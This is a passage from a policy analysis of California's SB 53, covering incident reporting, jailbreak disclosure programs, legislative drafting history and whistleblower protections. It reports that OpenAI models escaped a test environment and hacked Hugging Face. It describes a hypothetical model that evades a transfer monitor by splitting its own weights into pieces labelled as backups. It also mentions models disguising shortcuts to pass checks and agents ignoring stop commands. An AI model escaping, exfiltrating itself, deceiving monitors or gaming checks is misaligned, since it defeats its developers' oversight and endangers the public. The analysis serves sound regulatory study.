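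Confidentiality requirements can also be too restrictive. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programs that reward researchers for finding jailbreaks that elicit help with biological, chemical or similar weapons, but participants must sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these agreements have no end date and may prevent a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks requires no such agreement and explicitly lets researchers tell other companies, so a developer can evidently protect sensitive details without requiring researchers to stay silent indefinitely.

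A central collection of reports on unfixed flaws would attract hackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports on its own servers, though every recipient still has to keep its copy safe.

A safe harbor might also protect people with bad intentions, who could claim to be doing research when a company caught them making malware. Longpre and colleagues answered that protection would depend on what a person had done, so someone who used the malware or never reported the flaw would not qualify. This works better for lawsuits, where a court can examine the facts afterward, than for account suspensions, where a company may have to decide within hours whether someone is dangerous.

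Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to address this. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, much as the University of Michigan has done for researchers seeking Meta's social media data. Alternatively, companies could set up an independently reviewed appeals process for suspended researchers. Vetting might exclude the hobbyists who make outside testing so broad, while an appeal could leave an honest researcher without access for weeks. Combining the two would probably work better than either alone.

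Google has objected to disclosure programs for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if fixes did take that long, Google would still benefit from knowing which jailbreaks people had found.

Developers may also want to avoid these reports because a written warning could help someone prove in court that a company knew about a danger and did nothing. The working group had hoped that verified openness would instead reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits. If the fear of liability outweighs this benefit, voluntary programs will probably remain patchy, which strengthens the case for putting at least some of these ideas into law.

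### The separate proposals

A legislature could adopt any of the following without the rest:

1. **Legal safe harbor:** developers may not sue people who test their models in good faith.
2. **Technical safe harbor:** developers may not suspend good-faith testers' accounts, and testers can appeal to an independent reviewer.
3. **Disclosure programs:** each developer accepts flaw reports from anyone, including reports of jailbreaks, under published rules.
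4. **Standard flaw report:** researchers use one form that every recipient can read.
5. **Advance notice:** researchers tell those who can fix a flaw before publishing it, and are free to publish after a fixed period.
6. **Routing:** a coordination center sends each report to every developer, supplier and downstream company that the flaw may affect.
7. **Public record:** the center publishes known flaws and what developers have done about them.
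8. **Shared infrastructure:** the same system carries reports of flaws and of adverse events.

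## What must a developer report to California under SB 53?

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. The working group had not settled which events developers should report or what a report should contain. Legislators decided both in California's Business and Professions Code, where section 22757.11 defines the incidents and section 22757.13 sets out the procedure. The official text of both sections is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and Counsel Stack's later copy of the code gives the procedure in identical words.

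### The four kinds of critical safety incident

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of four descriptions. The law does not use the short names in the table.

| Kind of incident | What must happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering | Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Someone loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
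| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materializes | Harm resulting from that risk |
| Deception of the developer | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the behavior must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

A model's weights are the numbers that are adjusted in training and help determine its outputs. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's supervision, but the theft alone is not a critical safety incident. If spies copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was injured, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state. If the thieves later used the model to run factory machinery and it broke one worker's arm, the theft would count, because the law sets no minimum number of victims or severity of injury for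 this type of incident. The developer would also have to connect the injury to the theft, which may be hard once someone else has the weights.

Theft of a model's weights that damages only property is not a reportable critical safety incident, unless the damage is large enough to qualify as catastrophic harm. The act's whistleblower protections use a separate definition of a critical safety incident, which includes weight theft that causes any property damage.

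The law does not define "loss of control". A model that left its test environment and broke into another company's computers would seem to be out of control in the ordinary sense, but the developer has to report it under this heading only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

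An injury is not always enough to require a report either. The patient who took ten times the correct dose on the advice of a pharmacy assistant was injured, but nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of the model in the usual sense, and harm to one patient is far short of a catastrophe. The developer would not have to report the error, although it is the sort of adverse event that the working group had in mind.

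### Catastrophic risk and its exclusions

The other two kinds of incident depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data may count.

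The incident must also be one of three listed kinds: expert help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or escape from control. Help with a weapon counts no matter how closely a human directs the model, but a cyberattack counts only if no human meaningfully oversees it. If a person used a model as a tool and directed each step of an attack on a power grid, the attack would fall outside that part of the definition, even if hundreds of people died.

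The exclusion for information that people can find elsewhere applies only if the other source is not a foundation model. A developer could point to a published textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot that gives the same instructions. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which seems to cover lawful military uses. Finally, it excludes harm from a frontier model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. If a chemical plant's control software failed while a frontier model was only summarizing the plant's email, the model's developer would not have to report the failure.

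SB 53 does not make entirely clear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialized". Suppose a model gives expert help to someone who releases a nerve agent, and 12 people die. On the more natural reading, the risk was of more than 50 casualties, so it did not materialize. On a wider reading, the risk was of a chemical attack capable of killing that many, so it materialized when the attack took place, and the 12 deaths are harm resulting from it. The act calls for a liberal construction that serves its purposes, which gives the wider reading some support, so a cautious developer would report the attack.

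The word "foreseeable" causes another difficulty. If a model caused a kind of disaster nobody could have predicted, its developer might argue that there had been no catastrophic risk to materialize. The definition therefore doesn't fit well with the working group's hope that reports would reveal harms nobody had anticipated.

### Deception without harm

A model deceiving its developer is the only kind of incident that the developer must report before anyone has suffered harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm", but the deception category still depends on risk.

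To qualify, the model must still use deceptive techniques against its developer, so misleading a customer isn't enough. The deception must also subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that openly switched off a monitor and recorded this in its log would probably not qualify, because it deceived nobody.

Suppose a company uses its own model to write code. To get past a monitor that flags large file transfers, the model splits a file into small pieces and labels them as routine backups. This is deception during ordinary work, so the remaining condition is that the behavior "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law gives no way to measure. The developer would find it hard to deny the increase if the file contained the model's own weights. But if it contained last week's test results, the developer could argue that the trick had endangered nobody, even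 though it might well have worked for the weights. The developer makes this judgment first, and Cal OES may never hear of a case that the developer decides not to report.

The exception for tests covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without it, safety researchers could create a reportable incident whenever they got a model to deceive them. But the exception might not apply if a model deceived its monitor during a test of its coding ability.

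None of the four definitions requires the developer to have released the model. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so the law may not cover a model early in training that has not yet used that much computing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

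### Deadlines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The duty covers any incident "pertaining to" one of the developer's frontier models, so it seems to include an incident at a business that uses the model. The business has no duty to report.

The deadline runs from discovery of the incident, and weight theft does not count as an incident until someone is hurt. Suppose a developer learns on 5 March that a thief has copied its weights. The stolen model causes an injury on 20 April, and the developer finds out on 2 May. The report is due by 17 May, more than ten weeks after the developer learned of the theft. By comparison, the federal cyber incident law that the working group cited allows 72 hours.

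SB 53 does not directly require developers to look for incidents. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they identify and respond to incidents, and they must follow it. Smaller frontier developers have no such obligation, and a company that doesn't monitor its model may discover very little.

The deadline shortens to 24 hours when the developer learns that an incident is likely to kill or seriously injure someone very soon. The statute lets the developer choose which authority to tell, as long as it suits the incident, such as a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, instead describes this as a faster report to Cal OES.

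The statute is better read as requiring a developer that has called the police under the 24-hour rule to report to Cal OES under the 15-day rule as well. The statute makes the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could be read to mean that the call replaces the report. But the two rules don't conflict, and if the call were enough, Cal OES might never receive reports of the most urgent incidents.

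A more serious weakness of the emergency rule is that it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a thief was about to use stolen weights to release a pathogen, nobody would have been injured yet, so the theft would not qualify and neither deadline would apply. An emergency rule should cover such threats before anyone is harmed, even though other laws might require a warning and most companies would surely give one anyway.

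### What the report contains

Cal OES must provide a way to report that includes four items. If the model in the earlier example had copied its own weights, the report might contain the following:

| Required item | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of the incident | 3 February 2027 |
| Reasons it qualifies | The model deceived us to get around our monitoring, outside any test for deception, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk |
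| Short and plain statement | While writing code for our staff, the model split a file of its own weights into small pieces, labeled them as backups and sent them to an outside server |
| Whether it involved internal use | Yes |

The list does not include the model's name or version, the number of people hurt, the cause, or what the developer has done to prevent a recurrence. Cal OES could probably ask for these, since the statute lists what the reporting mechanism must include but does not rule out additions. But a developer that gave only the four items could argue that it had met the statute's requirements. The FLARE-AI form for reporting flaws, by contrast, has up to 30 fields.

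A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. If it reported two injuries and later learned of 40, it could leave the report unchanged. The first report is still subject to SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk from their models, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

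SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful foundation models. For example, a company with one model above the threshold and a smaller one trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could choose whether to report an incident involving the smaller model. A company that had trained only the smaller model would not be a frontier developer, so this provision would not apply to it.

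### What happens to a report

The web page of Cal OES's cybersecurity unit, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a secure portal where developers can file reports confidentially. Cal OES must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

The law does not specify what a review involves. Section 22757.13 sets no deadline for it and gives Cal OES no power to demand more information or order a developer to fix a model. Cal OES therefore has to work mainly with what developers choose to write in their reports. The Attorney General has investigative powers under other laws. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, October 2026) reported that the Attorney General had served OpenAI with a subpoena for details of its model security.

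In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) include the triage of incident information among the design choices that California still has to make well. They also say the state will need to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. They are sympathetic critics, and one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group whose approach the law follows.

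Cal OES or the Attorney General may send a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. A health regulator could therefore receive a report about a medical disaster, as the working group wanted, but only if officials decided to share it.

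Other developers are not on the list. The working group had suggested giving them anonymized findings, because a problem in one model may also exist in another. SB 53 neither requires such warnings nor sets up a way to send them. The reporting section does not prohibit the developer from warning its competitors directly.

The California Public Records Act generally lets people request documents from state agencies, but SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such a limit, and their reason was that releasing the reports might endanger the public or make it harder to deal with an incident. This is persuasive for a report that describes an unfixed weakness. But the exemption has no end date, so it also covers reports on weaknesses that the developer fixed years ago, for which the reason is less persuasive.

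Beginning on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 doesn't explicitly require Cal OES to publish the report.

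Anonymity may be hard to preserve because so few companies train frontier models. If Cal OES reviewed only one incident in a year, almost any useful detail might identify the developer. Thirty incidents would be enough for informative totals, but that many critical safety incidents in a year would be alarming.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, even if no incident has occurred. A company might use a new model to write code or run experiments for months before releasing it. Its transparency report on the model is not due until release, so these summaries may be the state's first official information about the risks.

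A developer must submit summaries every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. The law does not define "reasonable". Under the default schedule, a company that began using a model in January and released it in September would submit two or three summaries before the public transparency report. A company on a yearly schedule might submit none in that time.

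The duty also depends on the developer having an assessment to summarize, and SB 53 doesn't set a minimum number of assessments. The law requires the developer to describe in its framework how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, and to follow that framework. A vague framework could therefore lead to infrequent or uninformative summaries.

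Secrecy rules are stricter for these summaries than for incident reports. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know and protect the documents from unauthorized access. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the annual report does not have to cover them. The provision that lets officials share incident reports with other agencies does not mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could share one with, for example, a federal agency investigating the same model.

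The statute's provision on redactions applies to documents that developers publish, whereas the summaries go privately to the state. Cal OES would therefore have a good argument for insisting on unredacted versions, although Goodwin describes developers as free to redact them. Even an unredacted summary can leave out a great deal.

### Federal rules as a substitute

Some companies worry about having to report the same incident to several governments. SB 53 addresses this with a procedure that could let a federal rule take the place of California's:

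1. Cal OES adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. A developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to comply with the federal document instead.
3. As long as the developer meets the federal standards, it complies with California's reporting section. If it fails to meet them, it violates California law.
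4. The developer can withdraw its declaration. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

The federal document doesn't have to require reports to California. If every developer chose the substitute, Cal OES might receive no incident reports directly and would depend on federal officials to share theirs. Developers would still have to send it summaries of risk from internal use, because a different section of the code requires them.

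Cal OES can designate even a federal guidance document as a substitute, though such a document may not be binding under federal law. A developer that chose to comply with a designated document would be bound by it in California. By the start of October 2026, OpenAI and other companies had agreed to a nonbinding safety framework with the White House, which Duball describes as covering internal oversight and independent audits. Being nonbinding would not necessarily disqualify the framework as a substitute, but Cal OES would have to conclude that it was a federal guidance document and that its incident reporting standards were at least substantially equivalent to California's.

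This procedure is separate from preemption, in which federal law overrides state law whether or not California agrees. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, a contract for classified work might forbid a developer to disclose an incident that SB 53 would otherwise require it to report.

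### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to report an incident, fails to send a required summary, makes a prohibited false statement or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, with revenue just over $500 million, and is negligible for the biggest technology companies.

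Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty section, 22757.15, names only "a large frontier developer", both in the bill that Newsom signed and in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model, conceal a fatal incident and face no penalty under SB 53 itself.

The Attorney General might still be able to act under another law, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53's penalty section. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, which might include a smaller developer's failure to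 report, but relying on it is less certain than relying on an explicit penalty.

Officials also have to find out that an incident has gone unreported. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI was arguing for stronger federal rules, but the text of SB 53 largely supports its objection, since the law doesn't require routine inspections or audits.

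SB 53 also offers companies little reward for reporting. A developer that reports a critical safety incident gets confidentiality but no immunity, whereas a pilot who reports a near miss to NASA gets some protection from punishment. The penalty for not reporting may not be enough on its own to persuade a company to file a report that could help start an investigation or a lawsuit worth far more than $1 million.

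## How did drafting change California's incident-reporting rule?

SB 53 had no incident-reporting rule when the California Senate first passed it, by 37 votes to none, on 28 May 2025. Wiener added one on 8 July, and legislators rewrote it on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. In general, the July amendments strengthened the rule and the September ones weakened it. LegiScan lists no later amendments, so Newsom signed the 5 September version.

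Two staff analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53* (2025), record most of the changes and some of the reasons for them. The first covers the two July versions, and the second, written for a hearing on 11 September, covers the final version.

### Who reports, to whom and when

| Term | 8 July | 17 July | 2 September | 5 September (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
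| Recipient | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Deadline for imminent danger | None | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual revenue above which a developer must report | No minimum | $100 million | $500 million | No minimum |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |

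All four versions applied only to developers that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A start-up with such a model and $40 million in revenue would have had to report incidents under the first version, but not under the next two. It must report under the final version, because the $500 million revenue threshold determines only who has the heavier duties and who can be fined.

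The July version of the bill, however, would have required covered developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including small ones. The enacted law limits this duty to frontier models.

The 24-hour deadline came from a comparison with New York. In July, the committee's staff noted that the RAISE bill allowed only 72 hours for a report, and doubted that the Attorney General was the right person to respond to an emergency. Their example was a developer discovering that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. The staff didn't explain why the casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50, a change that made the rule slightly broader.

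They also gave no reason in September for replacing the Attorney General with Cal OES. Cost may have played a part. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September version for the Assembly floor, reports that the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to handle reports and enforce the law. The department said it couldn't absorb the cost.

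Whatever the reason for the change, it has the advantage of separating incident reporting from enforcement. The July text would have had companies report incidents directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue them for penalties under SB 53. The separation is weaker than the one between NASA and the FAA, however, because Cal OES may pass reports to other state agencies.

The penalties for not reporting also changed. Under the 17 July amendments, a developer would have faced a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $10 million for later ones, if it knowingly broke the law and created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The maximum for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody would have been $10,000, and the developer would have had 30 days to correct a first such violation without penalty. The enacted law has a single maximum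 of $1 million and no grace period, so it is more lenient toward the worst offenders but potentially harsher toward a company that files a report late by mistake.

### How injury became a condition

The definition of a critical safety incident changed more than the procedure did.

| Type of incident | 8 July | 17 July | 5 September (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering | Any unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration | Unchanged | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
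| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | Unchanged | Same words, but a narrower definition of the risk |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any deception that subverts controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | Unchanged | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
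| Dangerous capability | Not included | The first time a model reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Removed |

Legislators made death or bodily injury a condition for the first and third types between 17 July and 5 September. It's unclear which of the two September rounds of amendments did this, because the floor analysis of the 2 September version doesn't quote the definition. Legislators may have made the change in stages. The act's separate definition for whistleblowers still counts weight theft that damages property, which could be a remnant of an intermediate draft.

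The new condition can delay a report by months. In the earlier example, a developer learned on 5 March that a thief had copied its weights, and the stolen model injured someone on 20 April. The July text would have required a report by 20 March, a month before the injury, but the enacted text did not require one until 17 May.

Removing property damage also narrowed the loss-of-control category. The amendments of 17 July counted intangible property as property, as the enacted law does, so the July wording might have covered the 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face if the models damaged data or other property there. The enacted category would exclude the attack if nobody was hurt, regardless of the property damage.

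The 17 July text included a fifth category, later dropped, that would have required a report before anything had gone wrong. Large developers test their models for dangerous abilities and set thresholds that call for extra safeguards. A developer whose model first crossed such a threshold would have had to tell the Attorney General within 15 days. The committee's staff quoted an April 2025 statement by OpenAI that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.

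This would have given the state an early warning, but the developer would have chosen the threshold and could have set it high to avoid reporting. Under the enacted law, the state may have to wait for the developer's next confidential summary of risks from internal use, or for the public report when the model is released.

Without the fifth category, the 24-hour rule no longer clearly covers the case the staff used to justify it. A model that helps someone develop a bioweapon may well have crossed a danger threshold, but the event probably isn't a critical safety incident under the enacted definition until the weapon harms someone. The September analysis still repeats the bioweapon example and the July statement that reporting should help to catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", although removing the category had made that much harder.

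At the same time, legislators narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The July versions counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the law counts only harm from a single incident. Suppose an unsupervised model steals $20 million from each of 60 banks over three months. Under the July text, the thefts could have counted as one scheme totaling $1.2 billion. A developer could now argue that they were 60 separate incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold. The July text also covered cyberattacks in which a model assisted a person, whereas the final text covers only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

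### Who asked for the changes

In September, the committee's staff attributed the narrowing to "opposition concerns". The opponents in July were mostly business groups. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it.

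The governor's office was also involved. At the September hearing, Wiener said he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders. Neither said who wanted the injury condition, and no letter quoted in the committee's two analyses includes a specific request for it.

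Industry's influence is easier to trace in the definition of catastrophic risk. CalChamber and its allies complained in July that including a "scheme or course of conduct" made the definition far too broad, and legislators later removed those words. The coalition also suggested excluding publicly available data and cases where the model's contribution was not material, and legislators added exclusions for both. But it also wanted to exclude blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, and all three can still count.

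The coalition also didn't get what it wanted on the reporting procedure. It argued that a developer shouldn't have to report incidents in systems run by other companies, which it may know little about. The final text still covers any incident "pertaining to" the developer's frontier models. The coalition also objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. Legislators kept the deadline but let developers amend their reports later. This seems a sensible compromise, since an early report can be useful even if it is incomplete. In September, the coalition still called the deadline inflexible.

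The final definition received little public debate. Wiener listed the main amendments for the committee on 11 September but didn't mention that several kinds of incident now required an injury, and nobody else at the hearing raised it. Each side had two witnesses with two minutes apiece. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print only late the previous week. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1 that day.

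### Who can widen the rule

Until 5 September, the bill gave the Attorney General power to issue regulations, but only on the definition of a "large developer". The Attorney General could have changed which companies had to report, but not which events they had to report. Removing the power therefore did not affect any flexibility the working group wanted over reportable events. The July text also barred the Attorney General from adding poorly resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, without new legislation.

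Legislators therefore removed a power over who must report, but none of the drafts seems to have included a power to add new kinds of incident.

CalChamber and allied business groups had objected even to the limited version. They didn't want the Attorney General to have "unfettered" authority over the law's scope, and suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might work better. The final law is closer to their view, since the Department of Technology's annual review under section 22757.14 produces only recommendations to the Legislature.

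That review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department might, for example, recommend lowering the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, which would make incidents involving more models reportable. But the review doesn't cover the definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk", so the department has no duty to consider whether weight theft should count when nobody is hurt, though it could probably raise the question anyway.

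Cal OES's only rulemaking power over incident reporting is to designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of California's. That power doesn't fill this gap, because no developer would have to opt into a designated rule, even one that covered more kinds of incident.

The Legislature therefore has to pass another bill to add a type of incident. This does not necessarily contradict the working group's advice, since the Legislature itself had expanded the data breach law that the group cited as a precedent.

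The group also wanted officials to revisit the incident criteria in light of the first reports. SB 53 departs more clearly from the group's wishes here, because it doesn't require Cal OES to assess whether the definition is working. If Cal OES's first annual report listed no incidents, legislators couldn't tell from the report alone whether the year had been safe or the definition had excluded what went wrong.

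### How far the result follows the working group

The group had advised starting with a "tightly defined set of harms", so supporters can fairly say that a narrow rule follows its recommendations. Billen told the September hearing that the last round of amendments brought the bill closer to those recommendations. But the Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, had already praised the 8 July version for its "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents". If that version was already narrow enough to follow the group's advice, the advice doesn't explain why legislators narrowed the rule further.

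The rule started narrow mainly to keep officials from receiving more reports than they could handle. The limit on reporting deception is the easiest to defend on those grounds. Models now do much of the routine coding at AI companies, and the July text could have required a report whenever a model disguised a shortcut to get past an automated check. The rule needed some test of seriousness, even if "materially increased catastrophic risk" is vague.

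There was also a reasonable case for narrowing the loss-of-control category. The July text set no minimum for property damage, so it might have covered an incident in which a coding assistant ignored its instructions and deleted $200 worth of a customer's files. A minimum of, say, $1 million would have excluded trivial cases while still covering larger incidents that harmed only property.

The injury condition for weight theft is much harder to justify. Few companies have frontier models, and successful thefts of their weights are presumably rare, so there would be few reports to handle. The July wording was somewhat too broad because it would have covered an employee who opened a file without permission. Legislators could have fixed that by limiting the category to cases where someone copied or altered the weights.

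The drafts changed less on most of the group's other advice. Every version combined mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public. The drafts from 17 July onward allowed officials to share reports with agencies that had relevant expertise, and the September text added an instruction to consider the risks of doing so. No version adopted the group's suggestion to exempt developers that had done enough testing before release.

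The bill's opening findings also moved away from the group's vocabulary. According to the July version, "adverse event reporting systems" make it possible to monitor AI's effects after release. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), replaces that phrase with "incident reporting systems" and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. It also adds a finding that timely reports keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

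The change of term has little legal effect, since the duty to report applied to "critical safety incidents" all along. But it fits a law whose focus had shifted from learning from many kinds of harm toward alerting the state to disasters. At the September hearing, Wiener mentioned that chatbots had encouraged children to kill themselves, and said that this "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". A child's suicide after such encouragement would clearly be an adverse event as the working group used the term. Under the enacted definition, the developer would probably have to report it only if the death resulted from a loss of control over the model.

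## Who besides the developer can report, and what protects them?

A developer will report an incident only if it notices the incident, decides that it qualifies and is willing to admit it. Others may also know about the incident, such as a user who was hurt, an engineer at the company or a researcher testing the model. SB 53 lets anyone report a critical safety incident to the state, but protects only the developer's employees from retaliation. The final RAISE Act also lets anyone report, but has no retaliation protections of its own.

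### Members of the public

Under SB 53, Cal OES must provide a way for both developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Both use the same form. Cal OES "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so it could lawfully leave every public report unread. It also has no duty to reply or to ask the developer what happened.

Giving Cal OES some discretion over which public reports to review makes sense, because an open channel can attract many unreliable ones. But the office's annual report to legislators covers only incidents it has reviewed, so an unread public report would not appear even in the totals.

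The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's web page for the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offers the public the same confidentiality it offers developers. But it doesn't define a critical safety incident or explain what evidence to send, and refers readers to the full text of the law.

An ordinary person would struggle to provide some of the required information. To explain why an incident qualifies, they would need to know whether the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, which developers often keep secret. They could usually only guess whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

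How much a member of the public could prove depends on the type of incident. A model that deceives its developer does so inside the company, where the public can't see it. Someone might find stolen weights for sale online, but would still have to connect the theft to an injury. Cal OES would likely learn of a catastrophe that killed more than 50 people without a report from the public, although a witness might know how the model was involved.

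Reports from the public could probably help most with loss of control. Suppose a warehouse uses an AI agent to direct its robots. The agent ignores a command to stop, and a robot breaks a worker's leg. The worker has medical records and can describe what the robot did, but may not know which company's model the agent used or whether the warehouse had set the agent up badly. The warehouse's owner would have the logs. The owner isn't obliged to report, but could presumably do so as a member of the public.

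The law sets no standard of proof, so the worker could file a report on suspicion alone. Even an incomplete report might be useful if the developer had reported nothing to Cal OES, since it would give officials a reason to ask whether the developer had missed its deadline.

The working group wanted to hear from users, such as the patient who took the wrong dose. Users can report through California's channel, but only about a few kinds of event, which they will rarely witness.

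The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same rule, with DFS in place of Cal OES. The law firm Davis Polk likewise reads it as leaving the review of public reports to DFS's discretion. Legislators added this channel when they rewrote the bill. The version they passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to report but gave the public no way to do so.

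Neither law protects members of the public who report. If a developer closed a customer's account because the customer had complained to the state, the customer would have no claim under either law.

### Employees in California

SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code, in sections 1107 to 1107.2. They mainly apply to a "covered employee", which AGORA's copy of the law defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not retaliate against covered employees for making certain disclosures, or use a contract or policy to prevent those disclosures.

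To qualify for protection, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules for frontier developers.

The larger change was to protect employees who report dangers. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protected employees who reported violations of the law, but not those who reported dangers that broke no law. This matters for AI because even releasing a model that could help people make nerve agents might be legal. A covered employee can now warn the Attorney General about such a release and still be protected.

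*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that SB 53 also made the general whistleblower law more useful. Developers now have legal duties to report incidents, follow their frameworks and avoid misleading statements, and the general law protects any employee who reports a breach. A salesperson who learned that the company had concealed a fatal incident would therefore be protected for reporting it. But the company has 15 days to report an incident, so a salesperson who went to the state on the third day might not yet have reason to believe that anyone had broken the law.

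| Person | Reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Reporting a violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Other employee | Not protected | Protected under the general law |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected, unless a court treats them as an employee |
| Outside researcher or user | Not protected | Not protected |

The line between the first two rows is unclear. LawAI suggests that "covered employee" might include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. Until then, an employee outside the safety team who sees a danger can't be sure of protection.

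The danger must also be very large. A risk to 40 people would not count as catastrophic, however likely it was. LawAI worries that employees will keep quiet because they can't estimate the possible harm, particularly when the technology is new.

### Where employees can report, and what happens if they face retaliation

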